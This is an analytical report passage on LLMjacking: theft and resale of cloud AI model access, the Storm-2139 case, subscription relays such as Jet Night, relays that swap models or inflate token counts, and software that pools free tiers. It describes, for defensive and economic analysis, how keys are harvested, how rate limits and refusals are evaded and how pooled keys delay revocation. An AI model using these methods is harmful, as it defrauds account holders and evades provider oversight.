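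Permiso's work is independent, although Permiso also sells security. It confirms that people steal model access, enable models the customer hasn't requested, and run services for many users on someone else's account. Permiso's bill averaged $1,750 a day, less than 4 per cent of Sysdig's $46,080. AWS cut off the use about 35 hours after it surged.

AWS had reason to play the matter down. It told Krebs that the researchers had ignored basic security practices and that no customers had been at risk. But it didn't deny that strangers had used the key, and its own catalogue of attack techniques, *Resource Hijacking*, now describes intruders selling access to Bedrock models while the account holder pays. That is good evidence that the practice is real, though it doesn't show how large a typical loss is.

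Another cost estimate comes from the logs of a relay that Sysdig found later. Information Security Buzz reports that the relay handled more than 2 billion tokens in four and a half days, at an estimated cost of nearly $50,000, or about $11,000 a day. It held stolen keys from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so several victims would have shared the cost. Sysdig found another relay with 55 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

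The $50,000 is again an estimate. Most of it came from 865.59 million tokens on Claude 3 Opus, priced at $38,951.55. That is $45 per million, the midpoint of the input and output prices, so whoever calculated it assumed equal numbers of input and output tokens. If there were nine input tokens for each output token, the Opus use would have cost about $18,000.

The amounts that thieves are known to have used in 2024 were thus well below the headline figures, but still large for a person with little money. In its October report, Sysdig mentions stolen credentials on sale for $20 each, possibly from a group it calls CRYSTALRAY, but doesn't say whether they gave access to AI models. If a buyer had paid $20 for a key and used it as heavily as the role-playing service used Permiso's, the budget ratio would have been 175.

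### The same sum for a newer model

These estimates use models and prices from 2024. Prices per token have fallen since, but quotas have grown faster. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (February 2026) gives the model's default quota as 5 million tokens a minute, ten times the Claude 2 quota in Sysdig's calculation. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At the midpoint price of $9 per million tokens, Sysdig's method gives $64,800 a day in one region and $259,200 in four.

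That is too high, because AWS now counts output differently. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, each output token uses up quota at a rate that depends on the model. Suppose the rate for Sonnet 4.5 is five, in line with its prices. A million tokens of quota then buys either a million input tokens for $3 or 200,000 output tokens, also for $3. The mix no longer matters, and the maximum is:

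5 million × $0.000003 × 1,440 = $21,600 a day in one region, or $86,400 in four

AWS also sets a daily limit, but by default it equals the per-minute quota times the minutes in a day, so it doesn't lower the maximum.

Some later models have much higher default quotas, such as 30 million tokens a minute for Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 5.5 has the same quota and the same fivefold rate, the maximum charge at its input price of $4 per million tokens is $172,800 a day in a single region.

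A default quota of five million tokens a minute allows 7.2 billion a day, about the daily average for the Bun rewrite, which used dozens of copies of Claude. An intruder in an account with that quota could run agents on a similar scale until somebody cut off the access.

Many accounts have far lower quotas. AWS warns that new accounts may start with reduced ones. Ziva, a small software company, complained in May 2026 that it could send only ten requests a minute to Sonnet 4.5. It said that the default was 10,000 and that AWS had refused to raise its limit. If each request had 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a thief who used Ziva's whole quota would cost the company about $650 a day.

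Getting a higher quota is also harder than it was for Parks in 2021. AWS says it gives priority to customers who already use their full quota and may refuse others. A thief using an account with little activity may therefore be unable to raise a low limit. Even so, ten requests a minute, or one every six seconds, is enough to keep a single agent working all day.

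## Storm-2139 and the resale of stolen Azure access

Sysdig found signs in 2024 that people were reselling stolen access to AI models, but couldn't identify them. On 19 December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of such reselling, and two months later it named four people. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. The fullest account of how the group worked is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which gives only Microsoft's side of a lawsuit that doesn't seem to have reached a verdict.

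### From a stolen key to a finished image

The group used the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets Microsoft's cloud customers run OpenAI's models, including GPT models for text and DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that some customers' API keys were being used to make images that the service should have refused. It concluded that someone had stolen the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

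Microsoft's February 2025 announcement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, says the group collected keys that had been left exposed in public places. Programmers sometimes publish code with a key still in it, and thieves have software that searches for such mistakes. According to the complaint, however, nobody knows exactly how the group got all the keys, and at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in data from security breaches. Slides published by NCSL, an association of US state legislatures, give the number of compromised keys as 379.

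Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to others; and users, who made the images. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices.

The service relied mainly on two programs. One, called de3u, gave users a simple page where they could describe the picture they wanted without writing code. The other was a version of OAI Reverse Proxy, the relay program Sysdig had found in its own case. It sent de3u's requests to Azure with stolen keys, logged the users' text and saved a copy of each picture on a machine in Amazon's cloud. The relay could choose from a list of Azure accounts, so losing one key would not necessarily have stopped the service.

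According to the complaint, the misuse lasted about seven and a half weeks, from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024. Microsoft says the misuse would have continued if it hadn't cancelled and replaced the keys, so some stolen keys were apparently still working weeks after it first noticed the problem. AWS, by comparison, cut off use of Permiso's leaked key about 35 hours after that use surged. But the complaint doesn't give the lifespan of any single key, and the group may have kept finding new ones.

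### The people Microsoft named

The table gives Microsoft's allegations about the four. The tiers come from a chart in its announcement.

| Name and alias | Where they appear to live | Tier | What Microsoft says they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia, "Fiz" | Iran | Provider | Control of de3u's website and source code, and stolen Azure keys |
| Ricky Yuen, "cg-dot" | Hong Kong | Creator | A version of the relay for Google's cloud, and what look like stolen Google keys |
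| Alan Krysiak, "Drago" | United Kingdom | Provider | Stolen credentials, and a relay for Azure and several other companies' AI services |
| Phát Phùng Tấn, "Asakuri" | Vietnam | Provider | Stolen credentials, and a relay much like Krysiak's |

The tiers are loose. Microsoft's chart puts Yadegarnia among the providers, although someone who controlled de3u's source code could equally count as a creator.

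Microsoft also identified a person in Illinois whom it connects with the original relay program. It dropped its claims against that person because a criminal case might follow, but kept the right to bring them again. It says it has identified another person in Florida and, for the same reason, hasn't published that name either. Another defendant seems to live in Austria.

### What the users got besides free computing

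The amended complaint also covers seven users, none identified by legal name. Microsoft says four of them made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, didn't seem to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules. The complaint doesn't describe what they made.

Three of seven is a surprisingly large share for a lawsuit about harmful images. Microsoft had good reason to look for the worst users, so ordinary use may have been more common among other users. But the four who made the sexual images wanted something they couldn't have got from a normal paid account.

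Azure customers have to give an accurate name, location and contact details. The OpenAI service was open only to customers who met Microsoft's criteria. Azure normally stored prompts and results for up to 30 days, and Microsoft's staff could read anything its automatic checks had flagged. If they confirmed abuse, they emailed the customer and could suspend the account.

When someone used a stolen key, the records pointed to the company that owned it, and any warning or suspension would have gone to that company instead of the person using the key. The group's software also helped users get pictures that the service would otherwise have refused to make, and Microsoft says the resellers supplied detailed instructions.

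Stolen accounts hid the users from Microsoft's routine checks, but much less well from a determined investigation. Whoever ran the relay could see what the users asked for, and so could anyone who later obtained its logs. According to the NCSL slides, the seizure of a website early in the case gave Microsoft further evidence. By February 2025, the company had linked several users' aliases to countries.

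### What the images would have cost

The complaint gives no price per image. OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 for programmers in November 2023 at 4 to 12 cents an image, depending on size and quality, and Azure's price was probably about the same. At those prices, 200 images would have cost $8 to $24. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 separate acts of bypassing its protections. If each act produced one image, the total would have been $100 to $300.

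Most people who own a computer could afford that, so the price doesn't explain why someone who wanted a few hundred images would use a stolen account. Anonymity and the lack of refusals explain it better.

There is some evidence of what people paid for stolen access. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, apparent members of the group began blaming one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* reports that one email pointed to a server on Discord, a chat service, that offered Azure access for over $100. Krysiak allegedly ran the server.

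At 4 cents each, $100 would have bought 2,500 images directly from OpenAI. A customer of the Discord server who paid $100 and made 500 images would have used $20 worth of computing, for a budget ratio of at most 0.2. The customer would have paid at least $80 for things other than computing, which gives a very rough idea of how much they valued anonymity and the lack of refusals.

Some resellers offered text models as well as image models, and a customer who used the text models heavily could have saved money, since it is easy to use several hundred dollars' worth. Services that sell stolen access by subscription have since made the prices easier to compare.

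The $100 figure is weak evidence because it comes from an unidentified person who was trying to shift the blame. The same person claimed that the people Microsoft had sued first "don't even sell anything". If that is right, some users paid nothing. The complaint also joins the names of five providers with "and/or" when it says who sold access, so Microsoft doesn't have to prove that all five did.

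Microsoft also says the stolen service was worth more than $5,000. The true figure could be much higher, because $5,000 is the minimum loss for this kind of claim under the main US law on computer crime. But even $5,000 would have paid for between 42,000 and 125,000 images, and Microsoft mentions only "thousands" of harmful ones. Either the group also made many harmless images, or much of the use was text. Both explanations would fit with the three users who broke no content rules.

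The complaint alleges that the defendants wanted, at least in part, to avoid paying for tokens "at scale". This motive is more plausible for the providers than for someone making images. According to one of the emails in Microsoft's announcement, a single relay had over 3,500 users. If each had used $20 of Azure service a month, the total would have been more than $70,000 a month, which few individuals could pay. The stolen keys let a provider offer a service that they probably couldn't have financed, even if most of their customers could have paid for their own use.

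The complaint doesn't describe anyone running an agent. But an operator whose agent does something a provider forbids is in much the same position as the image makers. The provider can close the operator's account however much money the operator has. A relay with hundreds of stolen keys makes it harder to cut the operator off, because the provider has to find and cancel the keys one by one. The budget ratio doesn't measure this advantage. A user with a ratio of 0.2 got poor value on computing, but also got something Microsoft wouldn't have sold them at any price.

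### The seizure and the state of the case

Microsoft filed the case under seal, so the defendants didn't know about it when the court first acted. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website it considered essential to the operation. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft also revoked the group's access and hoped the site would show how the group made money. The amended complaint gives no figure for the group's income.

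A judge has to think the plaintiff will probably win to grant orders like these. Here the judge had heard only from Microsoft, so the orders don't prove that its allegations are true.

There is no sign of a final ruling. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that tracks the case, lists no news coverage after January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, reports the seizure but no judgment or arrest. The list does include such outcomes for other cases. For example, an Egyptian court imprisoned members of a group that sold phishing kits in February 2026, more than a year after Microsoft seized the group's websites. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer members of Storm-2139 to prosecutors, and it would probably have mentioned a conviction if there had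 been one.

The case may well end in a default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants never respond. In an earlier case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unidentified defendants. A similar ruling here would strengthen Microsoft's legal position, but the evidence would remain untested, because courts generally treat a plaintiff's uncontested factual claims as admitted.

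The court's early orders and the seizure are the best-established facts so far. The emails and forum posts that followed give some support to the claim that people were selling Azure access. But Microsoft is the only public source for the link between most of the aliases and real people, and for the number and content of the images. Microsoft left the images and prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading them further, which is reasonable but means outsiders can't check its description.

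The defendants could in theory lose far more than they saved. The copyright law Microsoft cites allows damages of $500,000 to $6.25 million for bypassing the company's protections 2,500 times, while the images might have cost $300. Collecting that money from people in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult, so the threat of damages probably matters more to defendants in countries whose courts would enforce an American judgment.

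## Services that sell stolen AI access by subscription in 2026

*The Rise of LLMJacking*, a 2 November 2026 report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes services that charge a monthly fee for AI models and run on accounts stolen from other companies. Storm-2139 sold stolen Azure access in much the same way in 2024, but the sums are now far larger. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, told journalists in Warsaw that the company had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now saw a real ecosystem, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*.

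### What the victims were charged

Google observed fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before the intruders lost access. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes both figures from the report. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

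This is better evidence than Sysdig's large figures from 2024, because Google is reporting charges it observed, while Sysdig mostly calculated what a thief could spend. The charges are unlikely to be typical, because a company that loses a few hundred dollars has little reason to call Mandiant. Google also sells cloud security. The victims' losses may be smaller than the charges, since providers sometimes forgive part of a bill.

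In several incidents, the victim's AI services were off until intruders used stolen keys to turn them on, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Sysdig and Permiso saw the same thing two years earlier.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes a report on two intruders. One, a group that Google calls UNC6993, created extra API keys in its victims' accounts, enabled the services it wanted and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. The other signed victims up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose the premium models. It got around rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud, and it checked the victim's billing page to see how the charges were growing.

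A quota is therefore a weaker limit than the calculations for 2024 assumed. If the provider limits each identity, and the thief can create identities, the limit on the whole account may be much higher or not exist. PurpleUrchin exploited the same weakness with free accounts, but a thief inside a company's cloud can create identities without filling in sign-up forms.

### The people who break in and the people who resell

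Google's researchers noticed that the groups that steal AI access now tend to be different from the groups that sell it. Some break into companies, while others run "LLM Mixers", Google's name for relays that pool stolen credentials, meter each customer's use and hide where requests came from. In one investigation, Google saw two separate groups working together on the same victim's AI access.

Google's September 2026 report on criminal uses of AI describes a group called UNC6780 that collects stolen logins for AI tools and sells them outright to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

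The thieves mostly got in with stolen cloud credentials. One group collected API keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off an alert. In another case, the attacker registered a web address that looked like it belonged to one of the victim's own machines and used it to pass the victim's AI access to a resale operation called newapi.pro. Help Net Security reports that the operation used up the victim's quotas to serve paying customers.

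Thieves can leave finding subscribers to resellers, who don't have to break into anything themselves. A buyer only needs to pay a fee and change the address where an agent sends its requests.

### Jet Night

Jet Night is the best-documented of these services. It sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month that supposedly includes the most advanced models. Google says a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250.

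One of Jet Night's suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, running up a bill of nearly $1 million for the victim, or about $2 a call. That bill equals about 16,700 of Jet Night's monthly fees, so if Jet Night had fewer subscribers than that, the calls would have cost more than its monthly income. Nobody has published the number of subscribers.

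Two dollars is a lot for one call; calls in Permiso's 2024 test cost a little under 5 cents each. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, a $2 call could consist of 400,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. An agent in the middle of a long job might send that much, but most of the input would normally come from the cache at a twentieth of the price. A relay that spreads one customer's requests over several stolen accounts would lose much of this saving if each account has its own cache. The victims would then pay more than the customer would have paid for the same work.

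It is even harder to explain how the bill grew so fast. A million dollars in eight hours is about $2,080 a minute. The default quota assumed earlier for Opus 5.5 allows at most $120 a minute in one region, so the thief would have needed more than 17 times that quota. The number of calls is less of a problem, since they averaged just over 1,000 a minute, about a tenth of the default limit Ziva reported for Sonnet 4.5.

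The victim may have had very high quotas, or the thief may have used many models and regions at once. The $1 million may also have built up over more than eight hours. Help Net Security attributes the whole bill to the 500,000 calls, but Infor.pl gives the number of calls and separately says that Jet Night cost the victim nearly $1 million. A longer period would fit better with the rest of Google's report, which describes the worst daily charges as "exceeding $100,000 in a single day", an odd understatement if one victim had lost nearly $1 million in a day. If the charges did build up over a longer period, the average call probably cost less than $2.

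The budget ratio for Jet Night's customers depends on how many of them shared the computing. The table is based on the assumption that the whole $1 million went to customers who had each paid for one month.

| Subscribers | Computing per subscriber | Budget ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 17 |
| 5,000 | $200 | 3.3 |
| 16,700 | $60 | 1 |

These ratios are averages from one victim's account. Jet Night presumably had other keys that month, so the true ratios were probably higher. A heavy user would also get far more than the average. To match the ratio of 40 that a fully used top Anthropic plan gives, a Jet Night subscriber would need to use $2,400 of computing in a month. At $2 a call, that is 1,200 calls, which a busy agent could make in a day or two.

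No one has published a count of how many subscribers run agents. In World Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示：LLM劫持正興起*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says attackers are using agents and tokens stolen from third parties to operate on a larger scale than defenders can. Very expensive calls would be consistent with attackers using agents, because agents use many tokens.

Google connected a particular victim's keys to Jet Night, which is much stronger evidence that the service uses stolen keys than its low price is. Google believes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys because its price is so far below the legal one. But a reseller could also offer a low price without stealing keys, by buying a $200 plan from Anthropic and sharing it among four customers at $60 each, though Anthropic wouldn't approve. The reseller would collect $240, and each customer could still use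 about $2,000 of computing a month at API prices.

### silver.inc and the size of the discount

Other resellers charge by use, at a discount. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, January 2026) describes a marketplace called silver.inc that offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 per cent off. Cohen and Fogel, who work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, say silver.inc had no legitimate authorisation to resell the access. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

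A discount converts easily into a budget ratio. If *d* is the discount as a fraction of the list price, then

*B* = 1 ÷ (1 − *d*)

so 40 per cent off gives a ratio of 1.7 and 60 per cent off gives 2.5. An operator with $200 could buy $333 to $500 of computing. For the light coding work in Anthropic's pricing example, the money would last 575 to 860 hours instead of 345. But a job like the Bun rewrite, priced at $89,200 on Claude Fable 5.2, would still cost at least $35,700. An operator who buys metered access at these discounts is still limited by a budget, though it goes about twice as far.

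Cohen and Fogel recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026. This count doesn't measure how much computing silver.inc stole or how many customers it had. By late January, 60 per cent of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign seeking ways into companies' internal systems, so many of the 35,000 sessions may have been unrelated to silver.inc.

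Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain with three parts. Bots search the internet for AI servers that their owners have left open, machines linked to silver.inc test those servers, and silver.inc sells the access. The tests came two to eight hours after the searches. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that silver.inc could have been using results from public scanning services instead of running the bots itself, so the timing is weak evidence that the same people did both.

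Many of the open servers ran Ollama, a free program for running downloadable models on one's own machine. These servers can't supply Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release it for download. If silver.inc really sold the models of 30 providers, some of its access must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from companies' unprotected chatbots or accounts with the providers.

Some sellers offer much larger discounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at up to 97 per cent off. If that discount applies to metered use, each dollar buys about $33 of use. If it applies to a $200 subscription, the buyer pays $6 for a plan that allows $8,000 to $14,000 of use a month at API prices, so each dollar could buy more than $1,000 of use. Reaching that figure would take a full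 month of heavy use, and the provider may block the account long before then.

### Pooled keys and the CrowdStrike case

Resellers pool keys so that the service keeps running when one is cancelled. If the 2025 relay with 55 DeepSeek keys spread its traffic evenly, each key carried less than 2 per cent of it. Pooling also makes the theft harder to notice. Sysdig estimated that another relay used about $11,000 of computing a day. Spread evenly over 55 keys, that amount would add about $200 a day to each owner's bill, which a large company could easily miss.

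But resellers sometimes send a great deal of traffic to one account. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a case from May 2026 in which an intruder had a long-lived key to a company's cloud account. The first attempts to use AI models through the account failed because nobody had filled in the provider's access form. The intruder obtained administrator rights and apparently submitted the form. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes. The provider's rate limits then took effect, and CrowdStrike recorded only a small number of requests after that.

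CrowdStrike, a security company, thinks most of the requests came from a relay's customers. The requests varied widely in length and went to many models in many regions. The intruder also seems to have sent very short requests, mostly to one large model, to check that the service was still working. The sudden surge in requests would make sense if a relay with plenty of waiting traffic had just added a new account.

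Shivam points out in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike gives no final bill. The number of requests is a poor guide to the cost. At Permiso's 5 cents a call, 200,000 calls would cost $10,000, and at $2 a call, $400,000. Some of the requests also produced errors and probably cost nothing. The rate limits kept the burst short, but even two minutes at the higher price would have been a serious loss.

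CrowdStrike discusses this case together with "cost harvesting", which means driving up a victim's AI bill to do financial harm. The term comes from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. CrowdStrike says cost harvesting was the most common technique in the catalogue's "impact" category, which made up 8 per cent of the ATLAS techniques it observed in the year to June 2026.

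The term "cost harvesting" doesn't fit resale very well. A reseller wants the models' output and would prefer the victim not to notice the bill, while someone trying to hurt a company might throw the output away. A large bill from pure sabotage wouldn't show that anyone had gained useful computing. Security companies don't always distinguish resale from sabotage. Cohen and Fogel also list silver.inc's activity under cost harvesting, but they mean only that it used computing without permission. CrowdStrike's percentage therefore doesn't reliably show how much computing operators are getting for their own use.

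### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

A buyer who pays half price for Claude may be getting a different model. Two groups of researchers have tested relays by sending the same questions to them and to the official services. Both groups chose relays that sell fairly openly, and neither established whether any of those relays used stolen keys.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access through their own keys, don't say where they get it, and serve countries that the official provider doesn't. They searched code published with academic papers and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers. Many of those papers' authors worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access.

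They then tested eight models on each of three popular shadow APIs, averaging three runs of each test. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through all three shadow APIs. Random guessing would score 20 to 25 per cent, depending on the number of choices. The three scores were so close that the services may have shared a supplier or a fault.

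The researchers also used fingerprinting, asking each model carefully chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed this test, and another three gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's. A failed test is good reason to suspect a swap but doesn't prove one, because fingerprinting is probabilistic. The worst medical scores could also have other causes, such as hidden instructions or different settings. Whatever the cause, a buyer whose model scores 37 per cent instead of 84 isn't getting what the official service supplies.

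Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 20 relays. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. They picked factual questions that the official model answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong, so a relay that had substituted a cheaper model would tend to score badly. They flagged at least one model on seven of the ten cheaper relays and on two of the other ten.

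With so few relays, a difference this large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time even if price had nothing to do with it. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven had gained or lost a flag, and six relays were flagged in both rounds. So a buyer who gets good answers from one test of a relay can't be sure what it will deliver two weeks later.

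Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could check account balances at six relays. All six charged correctly for the tokens they reported, but at one, those tokens included the unexplained extra ones. That relay might have been adding long hidden instructions to each request, which would use real computing, or inflating the count.

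Either practice can eliminate a discount. The table shows a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, sent to a relay that advertises Claude Opus 5.5 at half price. The request would cost 6 cents at the official price.

| What the relay does | List price of useful computing delivered | What the buyer pays | Budget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the right model and bills honestly | 6 cents | 3 cents | 2 |
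| Bills for 4,200 extra input tokens | 6 cents | 3.8 cents | 1.6 |
| Bills for 60,000 extra input tokens | 6 cents | 15 cents | 0.4 |
| Substitutes a model that costs a fifth as much | 1.2 cents | 3 cents | 0.4 |

On a flat-rate plan like Jet Night's, extra tokens would cost the subscriber nothing unless the plan has a hidden limit. But a service that pays for its own computing has a good reason to swap in a cheaper model for flat-rate customers. A service that runs on stolen keys has less reason to, since the victim pays for the expensive model.

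A relay can also read and change everything that passes through it, so an operator who connects an agent to a mailbox through a cheap relay is trusting an unknown person with the mail. Four of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested returned instructions to use software tools after the researchers had told the model not to use any. They found no confirmed case of a relay inserting harmful code in the 3,332 responses they screened, but they cite another study that found malicious changes in tests of agents with tools and credentials.

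These results may not apply to services like Jet Night. Wu and colleagues included only relays with English websites that took cards or PayPal and required a deposit of no more than $15, which ruled out any that accepted only cryptocurrency. A criminal service might cheat more often, because its customers can't easily complain to the police, or less often, because it doesn't pay for its computing.

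A cheap relay is not necessarily criminal. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they studied used free software for pooling and reselling model access, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. The same software can run a legitimate gateway for a company's own staff. Some resellers may pay for their keys and break only the provider's rules against resale. Others collect free trial credits, as Kirk describes in *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026).

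### Outages and rising prices

Jet Night has announced several outages on its Telegram channel. Google thinks these usually happen because a victim discovered the break-in and cancelled the keys. An agent can often save its progress and continue when the service returns, so an operator who isn't in a hurry loses little but time. The service is much less useful for an agent that has to respond to events as they happen.

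Some sellers offer "guaranteed access", meaning they replace a blocked account free of charge, according to LB.ua. The guarantee holds only while the seller stays in business and can find more accounts. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper.

Buyers seem willing to pay more despite these problems. The average price of AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief US's coverage of Google's September report. Demand rose sharply for logins to Claude, Gemini and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Collier said that criminals pay little for a private person's AI account but will pay for a company's. Part of the price increase could therefore come from a larger share of company accounts on the market rather than higher prices for the same kind of account.

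Kasada, which sells bot protection, reports a much larger change. On the criminal markets it watches, average sales of paid AI accounts rose from six to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed about the same. At that rate, sellers would have sold roughly 346,000 accounts in the quarter. It is hard to see how supply could have stayed flat unless sellers already had a huge unsold stock or Kasada had started counting sales differently. Its figures support the idea that demand is growing, but I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the increase.

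Higher prices reduce the budget ratio, which started very high. If the hypothetical buyer of a $20 key in 2024 had paid $40, the ratio would have fallen from 175 to about 88. It would have fallen just as much if the buyer had paid $20 but the owner had cancelled the key after one day instead of two.

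## Free tiers and trials pooled into unpaid AI access

Some cheap AI access comes from free allowances rather than stolen keys. People have written software that pools the free usage AI companies offer and passes it on to other programs.

### Turning a free chat page into an API

People who use ChatGPT or DeepSeek without paying type into a web page or an app. An agent normally needs an API, which lets programs send requests to a model and get answers in a fixed format. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that let agents use the free products instead. Such a program accepts requests as a paid API would, sends them to the free product as if they came from its own page or app, and returns the answers in the format the agent expects.

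The researchers counted a project only if it got free access to a model through a web page or app, offered its own API, and forwarded requests from that API to the free product. They left out projects that relied solely on paid subscriptions, official developer APIs or models on the user's own machine.

They began with 100 projects they had found by hand and judged that 76 qualified. They used these to work out what to look for, then ran 24 searches on GitHub and narrowed down the results.

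| Step | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Different projects in the search results | 5,181 |
| Without lists of links and tutorials | 5,032 |
| Offers an API in one of three common formats | 1,216 |
| Sends requests to a model and returns its answers | 767 |
| Gets the model use free | 510 |
| Confirmed by hand | 507 |

The AI coding tool Codex traced the requests through the code of the 1,216 projects, which left 510. The researchers read all 510 and rejected three. They also checked 100 projects that the screening had excluded and found two that belonged. After adding these two and the original 76 and removing duplicates, they had 513 projects.

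If those 100 were typical of the roughly 4,500 rejected projects, the screening missed about 90 more, though with so small a sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from about ten to about 300. The searches also covered only public code on GitHub, so they would miss any reseller that keeps its software private.

### What the projects can do

The 513 projects contain 1,588 paths to 64 AI services. A path is one route through the code from a request to a free model. About half the projects can use the free web version of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT.

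Of the 513 projects, 93 per cent were created in 2026, including 91 in September. This probably exaggerates the growth. The search couldn't find projects that had already been deleted, and 283 of those it found contain code older than the project itself, so many of the new ones are at least partly copies. Few attract much interest. The median project has one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark, while the most popular has 75,841.

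Hou and colleagues examined code rather than traffic, so their study doesn't show how many people use these projects, how many tokens they take or what that costs the providers.

It does show that some projects could support an agent. An agent has to tell its software which tool to run, in a format that a chat page doesn't normally return. On 210 paths, the project has the model write this instruction as ordinary text, then converts it to the right format. On half the paths, it rebuilds the earlier conversation, which an agent resends at each step.

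Nearly all the services restrict this kind of use. The researchers found terms of service for 62 of the 64, and 58 of those explicitly forbid at least one of the practices they examined. That count includes both outright bans and bans that apply only in some circumstances, such as commercial resale.

| Practice | Services that restrict it, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 |
| Passing the service on to others | 50 |
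| Getting around usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing an account | 48 |
| Opening several accounts or claiming free use repeatedly | 35 |

Opening several accounts matters most for pooling, but it is the practice that the fewest services restrict. Some of the 27 services that don't restrict it may still forbid pooled access under their rules on usage limits.

### How ten accounts become one allowance

Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, gives each free user 50 credits a month. A person with ten accounts has ten separate allowances of 50. If a relay holds the logins for all ten, it can use one account until its credits run out and then switch to another. The agent sees a single service with 500 credits a month:

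total allowance = number of accounts × allowance per account

None of the ten accounts exceeds its own limit, so to detect the pooling, Amazon would have to notice that one person controls them all. PurpleUrchin's miners posed the same problem on a much larger scale.

Because Kiro's credits renew, ten accounts would supply 6,000 a year without another sign-up. A welcome bonus gives people more reason to keep opening accounts. WorkBuddy, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, gives free users of its international edition 100 credits a month, plus 250 at first sign-in that expire after 14 days. Ten new accounts would provide 3,500 credits in the first month but only 1,000 a month after that. Someone who opened ten more every month would get at least 3,500 a month.

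Hou and colleagues found software for choosing or rotating accounts on 304 of the paths, or 19 per cent. The other paths mostly give a program the same free use a person gets by typing. Some don't need an account, because ChatGPT answers a limited number of questions without a sign-in.

In April 2026, the maintainer of a project that uses DeepSeek's free site raised concerns about people who registered accounts in bulk, pooled them, and used his software to relay requests for others.

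### Fraud at sign-up

Stripe, which processes payments for many AI companies, found suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4 per cent of their sign-ups. Plushcap's *March 2026 Summaries* (2026) dates the data to November 2025 to February 2026.

Stripe has since given higher figures. Its product manager Samuel Bakouch put the share at 14 per cent of new accounts in *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, a talk from April 2026, and at more than one in six a month later in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*. The problem may really have doubled in a few months, but Stripe was also improving its detection software, which it sells, and may not have counted the same thing each time.

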